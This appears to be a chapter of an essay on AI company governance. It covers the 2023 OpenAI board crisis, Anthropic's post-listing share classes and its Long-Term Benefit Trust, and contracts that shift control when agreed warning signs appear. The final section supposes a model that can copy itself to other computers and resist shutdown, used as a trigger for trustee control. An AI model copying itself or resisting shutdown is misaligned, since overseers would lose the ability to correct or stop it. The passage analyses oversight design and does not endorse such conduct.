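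OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk owned a rival, xAI, and would have gained from OpenAI's defeat, which is a good reason to doubt his motives. But his motives don't affect whether OpenAI kept its promises.

California has less reason to want OpenAI to fail, since the company employs thousands of people there. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A court could decide that claim without ruling on whether the Foundation really controls the company. The suit still puts outside pressure on OpenAI, regardless of how its directors vote.

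### The delayed listing

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock exchange listing in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" with everything happening in safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He added that OpenAI felt no pressure to hurry.

The explanation is plausible. Boot and colleagues point out that a listed company cannot choose its shareholders. New ones might object to further pauses. Listing would also lower the stake that shareholders need to sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. The rule that directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety should protect decisions to pause, but no court has tested it.

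OpenAI also had less principled reasons to delay its listing, and a company that cared only about its share price might have done the same. OpenAI was under investigation in California, and Bracy's coalition had asked the US securities regulator to hold up the listing until the company disclosed the risks of its structure. Ten state attorneys general had asked the same regulator to examine Altman's business dealings.

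## Why did OpenAI's board fail to replace its chief executive in 2023?

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The nonprofit controlled the company, so the directors needed no investor's consent. By the night of November 21 they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were giving up their seats.

### Five days in November

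Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After several directors left, the board consisted of Sutskever, Altman, president Greg Brockman and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman, which he sent only to them because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

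| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday, November 16 | The four directors sign the dismissal and tell Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she will be interim chief executive |
| Friday, November 17 | The board tells Altman at noon and removes Brockman from the board; Brockman and several researchers resign |
| Saturday, November 18 | Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues |
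| Sunday, November 19 | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch; Microsoft publicly offers to hire Altman and his team |
| Monday, November 20 | Most employees threaten to leave, and Sutskever joins them |
| Tuesday, November 21 | The two sides agree on a new board and Altman's return |

In its public statement, the board gave one reason for removing Altman, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, the largest investor, heard of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to court filings that GeekWire examined.

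At least nine in ten employees then signed a letter to the board threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati's name came first. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, report that 700 of 770 employees signed, while Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports more than 750.

Many OpenAI employees were about to become rich by selling their shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading an offer to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and employees had not yet been paid. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire the staff and match their pay and unvested shares.

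Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it helped choose the next board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates with Altman and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that he objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board could have ignored him. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman got his job back but did not regain his board seat at first, and he accepted an investigation into his dismissal.

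### Candour, beliefs or money?

The directors' testimony supports the reason they gave. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). She and McCauley had learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department saw no need for OpenAI's safety board to review a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo. When she checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the department, his account did not match Altman's, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

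The evidence against Altman in Sutskever's 52-page memo was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. He did not speak to Kwon or several other people named in the memo, and he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

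There are also signs of a disagreement about AI and how to serve OpenAI's mission. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which they thought would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was wrong at the time.

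No witness has identified a particular model that the board wanted to hold back and Altman wanted to release, or a risk that they estimated differently. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the investigation attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It came from a board whose members Altman had helped select, but it agrees with Toner's later sworn testimony.

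Beliefs about AI probably affected how much the candour problem mattered. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a chief executive's misleading report hides a serious fault. If the fault would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 5, and a board might settle for a warning. If it would do 10,000, the expected harm is 500, and the board might dismiss the executive. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that the board doubted it could trust what Altman was telling it at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A board that cannot trust its information also cannot tell whether its disagreements with the chief executive come from different judgments or from knowing less.

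Financial interests don't explain the dismissal well. Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, yet he voted to remove Altman, whom investors most wanted to keep. The directors may have had other motives. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he and Altman had discussed removing her from the board, so she had her own seat to protect. But Sutskever had doubted Altman since long before that quarrel. Nadella suspected jealousy but offered little evidence.

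Commercial interests explain the resistance to the dismissal much better. Employees stood to lose the share sale, and Microsoft had put $13 billion into a company that might collapse. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join Microsoft's competitors. Employees may still have sincerely believed that Altman was the right leader. Their letter accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, and they had not seen the memo. Since both money and sincere belief would have given them reason to sign, we can't tell from the letter which mattered more.

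Sutskever testified that he reversed his position on Altman's dismissal because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He also denied worrying about his shares. At the trial, he still defended the reasons for dismissing Altman but criticized how the board had done it.

### Why the legal right to decide was not enough

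Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 article *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* argues that real control, as opposed to the formal right to decide, depends on who has the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are good. Some projects are so bad that a boss who has learned nothing would rather follow the subordinate's recommendation than guess. If the boss learns the facts 30% of the time and the subordinate independently learns them 90% of the time, the subordinate's choice prevails in 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of cases, even though the boss has the right to overrule it.

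OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman but depended on him for information. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed", and McCauley testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. Dismissing Altman for lack of candour was partly an attempt to regain real control. The directors were no better informed about how employees were likely to react. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

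Better information would not have been enough, though, because the board also needed people to carry out its decision. In Van den Steen's theory of authority, whether people obey depends on what they would lose if they were dismissed. Theo, the Plover engineer, obeyed Mara's order to wait because he would have gained 4 by disobeying but lost 5 by being dismissed. If a rival offers him a similar job that reduces that loss to 1, he disobeys, even though his beliefs and his bonus have not changed.

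Microsoft made this kind of offer to almost everyone at OpenAI at once. Leaving together was also cheaper than leaving alone. Employees would keep their colleagues, and the shares they abandoned would be worth little anyway once most of the staff had gone. The board still owned a great deal, but not enough to make people stay:

| Asset | What would have happened if the staff had moved to Microsoft |
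|---|---|
| Researchers, engineers and executives | They could leave, with Microsoft matching their pay and unvested shares |
| Computing power | Microsoft already supplied it |
| The right to use OpenAI's technology | Microsoft already had a license |
| The models themselves and the OpenAI name | OpenAI would keep them |
| The pending share sale | It would probably fail |

Nadella later testified that if OpenAI had imploded, the technology "all just doesn't disappear", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, written during the crisis, called what would be left an "OpenAI rump state". In Hart and Moore's theory, an owner's power comes from being able to exclude people from an asset. OpenAI's directors could exclude employees from the company, but the employees could still get the computers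 they needed elsewhere.

The directors briefly explored a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a call that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive director. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has denied arranging the call and disputes his claim that the other directors favored a merger. Sutskever testified that the idea was soon dropped because of practical obstacles, but he did not know what they were. One may have been the need for consent from Microsoft, whose 2019 investment had given it an effective veto over mergers and over dissolving the company, though not over the choice of chief executive.

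Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's reason for holding out. Destroying OpenAI could serve the mission only if it stopped or slowed the work. Once the staff could move to Microsoft, refusing to reinstate Altman would probably mean that he continued the same work there, outside the nonprofit's control. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" and made the employees' threat much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Even a director who still thought Altman unfit could now prefer to reinstate him under a board with some control over him.

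### Did the guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter accept the usual criticism that mission guardians may be too weak, but argue that guardians can also do too much, because they do not answer to investors or share in the gains and losses. Such guardians may hurt investors and also weaken their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Its first case is Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months,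 according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. The board's decision led Unilever to override the directors in 2022 and permanently allow the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Several leading researchers left later. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe. They prefer Anthropic's structure, which includes an investor override, and expect the threat of removal to stop guardians from going too far.

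Some later events support this account. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future models, in May 2024, and Campbell's team later that year. But it might have disbanded both teams even if the board had never acted. Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. Fried and Reiter also count Murati among the safety-oriented researchers who left, although she testified that her complaints about Altman were "completely management related".

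Two cases are a very small sample, and Fried and Reiter chose a narrow category. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are common in several European countries. These companies have been fairly profitable, and scholars consider them better at keeping to a mission. The foundations generally own a large part of the business, so they have income as well as control. This may explain why they have done better than guardians with control alone.

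The two boards' failures are also easier to see than any successes. For about two decades, Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately, so outsiders don't know how often the directors got their way. Both boards were also less insulated than the theory requires. Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's board, and employees and Microsoft defeated OpenAI's board even though they had no legal power to remove it. A shareholder vote might have ended OpenAI's crisis with less damage, but investors got most of what they wanted without one.

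Poor execution is a serious rival explanation. Sutskever called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and said it had accepted poor legal advice. The directors gave Murati less than a day to prepare and did not make sure that she would defend the decision. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati waited to see which side would win without realizing that her support could decide the outcome. The directors also gave the staff and Microsoft almost no evidence to support their decision. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation.

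A better-prepared board could have checked the memo's claims, found a successor whom the staff respected, and waited a few weeks for the share sale to close. These steps might have won over many employees. But they would not have changed Microsoft's license or its ability to hire OpenAI's staff, and a longer process would have given Altman more time to find out and organize against it.

Fried and Reiter's argument is strongest as a warning about failed attempts to replace a chief executive. Suppose replacing an unfit one would help the mission by 100 units, while a failed attempt would harm it by 50. Guardians should act if their chance of success is above one in three. OpenAI's board may have overestimated its chances, but guardians who never act will leave every unfit chief executive in place. Executives who know this have little reason to listen to them. An investor override makes the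 problem worse when caution is expensive, because investors are then most likely to use it.

### Or was the mission already drifting?

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for how listed companies gradually give up their social commitments. Suppose a shareholder would sacrifice $10 per share to keep a company from polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $2 above the market price. If the shareholder's decision has only one chance in 1,000 of settling the outcome, the expected harm from selling is worth only $0.01 per share to them, while the gain is $2. Most shareholders therefore sell, even if all of them would prefer the clean company. Managers who foresee this start polluting first, so that no bidder can offer more.

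Hart and Zingales's remedies include boards that shareholders cannot control. OpenAI had such a board, but it gave no protection against the employees and suppliers whom *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls superstakeholders. The argument that one person's choice hardly affects the result could also apply to the employees' letter. Someone who valued the nonprofit's independence could still sign, since theirs would be one signature among 700 and refusing might be awkward.

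We would expect drift to be gradual, and there is some evidence of pressure well before the dismissal. In 2022, people inside OpenAI cited $100 million in revenue more often than any other goal. Murati testified that Altman had called this goal important for keeping Microsoft's investment. Microsoft could exert this pressure without a vote because OpenAI needed its money. Campbell also noticed a shift from research toward products during her years at OpenAI.

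However, the word "amoral" implies too much about motives. Commercial products paid for the computing that OpenAI thought its mission required, and Sutskever, who helped to remove Altman, testified that without funding there would be "no big computer". The theory would have more support if employees with few shares had been much less willing to sign, but at least 90% of employees signed, which left few non-signers to compare them with.

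Employees with this much power can also support a board against the chief executive. Mills reported that many employees think some internal models are unsafe to release. If a board tried to hold back one of those models and the chief executive objected, a mass threat to resign might help the board.

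## Who controls Anthropic since it went public?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is meant to protect the company's mission, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), but even if all the buyers voted together, they could not outvote the founders on those matters or choose most of the board.

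### The Trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust was to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, that let the Trust elect and remove some directors. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first and three within four years, as milestones based on time and fundraising moved power from shareholders to the Trust.

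The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. Until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could agree on one. A supermajority of shareholders could also change the powers without the trustees' consent, an investor override meant as a "failsafe" against them. The supermajority was reportedly 85%. The charter set the voting thresholds, which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines.

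With an 85% threshold, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could protect the Trust. Investors divided over the trustees' caution would not have reached 85%. They might have reached it if the trustees had threatened to wipe out everyone's investment, because they would all have shared an interest in stopping the trustees.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders might be able to overrule or abolish the Trust, and that the public could not tell how easily they could do so because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

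### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus from October, describes five classes of shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists the board seats and the largest outside stakes from the final prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Income rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
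| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon (14.6% of all stock) and Google (13.4%) | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote, so the founders can choose all three. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1% of that vote, and their total share is higher because they also own Class A shares. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A shares would normally give them no influence over the results of shareholder votes.

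Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. These shares generally become Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Alongside the listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Five of the seven already supply it with chips or computing capacity.

These suppliers have contracts as well as shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. If a delayed release reduced that revenue, Anthropic could find it harder to raise money even though Google had no vote on the delay. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

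Anthropic can also resist pressure more easily than a company about to run out of cash. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the share sales brought in about $117 billion more after fees. According to Zinner, $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30. Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months, but commitments of roughly $900 billion over a longer period would make a pause of several years much harder.

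### Rules for when people disagree

The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. This keeps investors and founders from voting trustees out, but a trustee who often disagrees with the others may not get another term. If reappointment also takes a simple majority, three trustees could replace the other two within a year. The trustees receive no shares, so they have no stake in Anthropic's profits, but they reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which gives them a financial reason to stay on good terms with each other.

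The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before making an appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that stock exchange rules normally require the committee's members to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board. Advance notice gives the founders a chance to argue against a candidate, but not the power to veto one.

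The Trust has four of the seven board seats, the smallest possible majority, but one of the four requires an additional approval. If that approval never comes and the seat stays empty, the board has three directors from the Trust and three from the general vote.

In a similar case before the listing, the Trust went about five months without using its right to elect a majority of the board. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the Trust's board seats in May, and the seat was still vacant in early October, as the pseudonymous loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The Trust's three remaining directors could not have won a vote against the other three, because the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

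The founders vote their Class F share as a group. If no majority of them agrees, they must cast its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three, and 70% of the Class A votes favor a proposal. The founders' company then casts 70% of its votes in favor too, and the proposal passes with 70% overall. Public shareholders can therefore affect the outcome when the founders are divided, although the founders' own Class A shares also count towards the 70%.

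When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side always has a majority, so this rule applies only if a founder abstains or leaves. Otherwise, any four founders can cast the whole 50.1%, even if the other three think the decision is a serious mistake.

**When the founders leave.** Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three general directors, while the Trust would keep its four seats. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, which usually slow a hostile buyer. At Anthropic, the longer terms would matter most if the Trust had also lost its Class T share, because no buyer could win a majority of the board while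 the Trust elects that majority.

Employees vote their Class E shares only on changes to certain protections in the company's structure, so they have no vote on model releases or the choice of chief executive. An employee who joins a competitor loses these shares. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, Anthropic's employees have a formal vote they can use without threatening to leave, although they could still leave together.

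### Who can overrule the Trust now?

Delaware law gives Class T a separate vote on charter changes that would harm its rights. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter offered no way to avoid that vote. loops found that even converting the Class T share into common stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. It inferred that any power to overrule the Trust must come from the then-unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic has since filed the trust and founder agreements publicly with its prospectus.

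Mowshowitz, who read the October prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together, but that neither group can do so alone. Outside shareholders cannot overrule it through the general vote, because the founders have more votes than all of them combined.

| | Before the listing | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the Trust | Shareholders with a supermajority, reportedly 85% | Founders and employees acting together |
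| Who can prevent it | Shareholders with slightly more than 15% | The founders, or enough of the employees |
| Main risk | Investors unite to protect their money | Executives and staff unite against their supervisor |

The override has therefore moved from investors to founders and employees. This weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, which was that investors could restrain guardians who went too far. Founders and employees would also lose money if the trustees ruined the company, so they too have a reason to restrain the trustees. But several founders are executives, and the Trust exists partly to make sure that somebody supervises them.

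In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated the board by threatening to destroy the company. Anthropic has given its own chief executive and staff a lawful way to win a similar dispute, by voting. A vote would do less damage than such a threat, but it would also be easier to organize, since nobody would have to find another employer first.

How well the Trust is protected depends on how large a majority of employees must agree. Even a high threshold might not be enough in a crisis. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting Altman, some perhaps because their colleagues did. Anthropic's employees will find it easier to support the Trust if they can vote privately.

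### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a powerful new model. The executives put the risk of serious harm at 2% and want to release it. The trustees, who have seen the same test results, put the risk at 20% and want to wait. Anthropic's scaling policy and outside evaluators have not resolved the disagreement.

| Step | Who decides | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees advise against the release | The executives | The executives |
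| The board votes on it | Seven directors | The Trust, but only if all four of its directors oppose the release and the other three support it |
| The Trust replaces a director who voted for the release | The trustees, with an additional approval for one seat | Usually the Trust |
| The new board dismisses a chief executive who resists | A majority of the directors | The Trust |
| The founders try to overrule the Trust | The founders and the employees | The founders if the employees agree, otherwise the Trust |

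The executives prevail at first because the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees influence Anthropic by advising it and choosing directors.

The board vote is harder for the Trust to win than its majority suggests, because the directors it elects must use their own judgment and may find the executives' case convincing. If each of the four independently has an 80% chance of agreeing with the trustees, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice the directors would influence each other, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. With one seat vacant, even three united directors could only tie the vote.

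The Trust can replace directors who disagree with it, but this takes time, and the executives might release a model before the new directors can stop them. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A trustee who learned about an ordinary release only from the news would be too late to stop it.

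If the Trust did get a united majority, the founders could not save the chief executive through the general vote, which elects only three directors, and would have to turn to the employees for support.

The employees therefore hold the deciding vote in the last step. By Mills's account, many of them already think Anthropic's strongest internal models are unsafe to release, so they might well support the Trust. But most of them probably also own shares whose value depends on new models. If they voted to overrule the Trust, we could not tell from the result whether they thought the model was safe or wanted to protect their shares. A survey of their risk estimates before the dispute would help us tell which.

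Public shareholders do not have a deciding vote at any step. They could sell their shares or sue over how the directors balanced profit against the public benefit, though a court would probably defer to the directors.

The same rules apply if the founders are more cautious than the trustees. For example, the trustees might think a medical model would save many lives, while the founders want to keep testing it. The Trust could eventually install directors who would order its release, but the founders and employees could overrule the Trust to prevent this. The structure favors whatever the founders and employees agree on, whether that means more caution or less.

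### Control with little income

According to Van den Steen's theory, the same people should have both control and income. Anthropic has separated the two more thoroughly than Meta or SpaceX. The Trust has a majority of the board but no income, and the founders have a majority of the general vote but only a small part of the income.

Each founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4% of the company, and the seven together own about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% before the listing and called it one of the smallest for a founder-CEO taking a company public.

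Under Van den Steen's rule, Anthropic's founders, with 10% of the income and certain they were right, should decide only if the other owners were less than about 56% sure that the founders were wrong. That threshold is close to Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta and far below Elon Musk's 86% at SpaceX. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This would leave them with about 2% of the company and weaken their claim to control, lowering the threshold to 51%.

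A smaller stake does reduce the founders' conflict of interest with the public, which is an advantage the rule leaves out. If an early release added $10 billion to Anthropic's value, a founder with 1.4% would gain about $140 million, while one who had given away 80% of that stake would gain about $28 million.

This advantage has limits. At $83 a share, a founder who kept only 20% would still have about $4 billion. A founder who plans to give money to charity, like a director of OpenAI's Foundation, may also have unselfish reasons to want the shares to rise. So far, the founders have sold very little. They sold 23.65 million shares between them in the offering, as Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports, or about 1.4% of what they owned.

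The founders can also give away shares without giving up votes. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the votes no matter how few other shares they own. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote them.

The Public Benefit Fund's shares carry income but no general votes. The Trust has votes but no income, unlike OpenAI's Foundation, which controls the board and owns about a quarter of the shares. Anthropic's trustees therefore have less reason than the Foundation's directors to want a high share price, but they depend on Anthropic for any money to spend on staff or research.

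### What critics say, and Anthropic's reply

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when profit and safety conflict, three years after most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. Anthropic's Trust has not yet faced a public dispute with the executives, so we can infer little about its real power from its formal powers. It may have changed decisions in private, and outsiders would not necessarily know. But it left a decisive board seat empty for months, which does not suggest that it is preparing to challenge the executives.

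Another objection is that the trustees are not mainly experts in AI safety. At the time of the October filing, four of the five positions were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

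Shah has been a trustee since 2023. Anthropic announced that two other founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, have left. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

The trustees choose directors and do not judge models themselves, so skill at choosing people may matter more than technical knowledge. But the directors they have chosen are not AI safety researchers either. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience selling products that can both cure and harm people is useful here, but neither he nor Liddell can check the executives' claims about a model as easily as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano can at OpenAI. However, a Trust made up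 entirely of AI safety experts might be too cautious.

Anthropic defends the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, investors might demand faster returns, and the founders have thought about the dangers of AI for longer than almost any shareholder. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic will probably spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors might not be patient if they could replace the board. The investors who bought at $83 knew they would have little power, and the shares closed at $88.91 the next day. As with SpaceX, this shows that buyers accepted the founders' control, though they may have expected the founders to put profit first.

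The argument is better as a defense against impatient investors than against the founders' own mistakes. The founders chose to build advanced AI because they thought they could do it safely, and people tend to overestimate the plans they choose. The Trust could correct that error, but the founders can overrule it if they persuade their employees, many of whom joined because they shared the founders' beliefs.

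Anthropic says the rules for losing the Class T share "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are weak protection on their own because they are hard to enforce.

The Trust will become more important as Anthropic's founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough of them have gone, since no other group would then elect as many directors. The trustees' limited knowledge of AI safety would matter more without the founders there to advise or overrule them when they choose the people who supervise Anthropic's models.

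## Can control move to someone else when agreed warning signs appear?

Anthropic's trustees and executives could agree beforehand on a warning sign, and on who takes over if it appears, rather than fight over a release for months by replacing directors and lobbying employees. Bank loans already work on this principle. They usually come with conditions called covenants, such as keeping the company's debts below four times its annual profit. While the managers meet the conditions, they run the company as they like. If they break one, the bank can demand all its money back at once. Few companies could pay, so the managers have to bargain, and the bank can insist on spending cuts or a new chief executive. Some of the venture capital contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied moved votes directly when a company missed a target. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the reason for such deals is conflict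 of interest, but disagreement can also make people willing to sign them.

At an AI developer, the trigger would be evidence of danger rather than poor profits. Suppose Plover now has several trustees. Its charter could let the managers decide on releases until an outside laboratory finds that a model can copy itself to other computers and resist shutdown. From then on, the trustees would decide.

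### Why people who disagree can sign such a deal

Plover's managers think there is a 5% chance that the next model will show the warning sign, and the trustees think there is a 60% chance. Each side values control after the sign at 100.

| What the trustees would receive | Managers expect to lose | Trustees expect to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control now, whatever happens | 100 | 100 |
| Control if the sign appears, at each side's own estimate | 5 | 60 |
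| Control if the sign appears, if both put the chance at 30% | 30 | 30 |

Suppose the trustees have a veto over every release, which both sides value at 20. If the trustees exchange it for the right to take control when the warning sign appears, the managers expect to gain 15 and the trustees 40. If both sides put the chance of the sign appearing at 30%, the managers would refuse, because they would be giving up control with an expected value of 30 to remove a veto worth 20.

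Van den Steen showed in a 2002 note that people with differing priors each expect new data to prove them right. Suppose the laboratory's test finds the warning sign in 90% of dangerous models and mistakenly in 2% of safe ones. If the managers think there is a 3% chance that the model is dangerous, they will see about a 5% chance that the test finds the sign. If the trustees think there is a 66% chance that the model is dangerous, they will see about a 60% chance.

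| Chance that the model is dangerous | Managers' estimate | Trustees' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 3% | 66% |
| If the sign appears | 58% | 99% |
| If the test is clean | 0.3% | 17% |
| Average result that the other side expects | 35% | 20% |

The managers expect the test to lower the trustees' estimate from 66% to 20% on average. The trustees expect it to raise the managers' estimate from 3% to 35%. Neither side expects its own estimate to change on average, so both can sign the agreement believing that the other's estimate will move closer to their own.

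If control after the sign is worth 100 to both sides, the exchange is only a bet, because at any shared probability one side must lose. But if the sign appeared, the managers' estimate of the risk would rise to 58%. In the earlier example, a release was worth making only if the risk was below 10%, so managers who take the harm into account would hold the model back themselves. Control might then be worth only 30 to them. Both sides would gain at any shared probability between 20% and 67%, and the deal would pass the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues. The trustees would still want control, because the managers might change their minds once the profit was within reach.

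### What can go wrong

Accountants have rules for measuring profit, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a model "can resist shutdown". If the contract is vague, each side will interpret the test result according to what it already believes. Even with a precise test, a manager could dismiss an alarm in good faith, because 42% of alarms would be false by the managers' figures.

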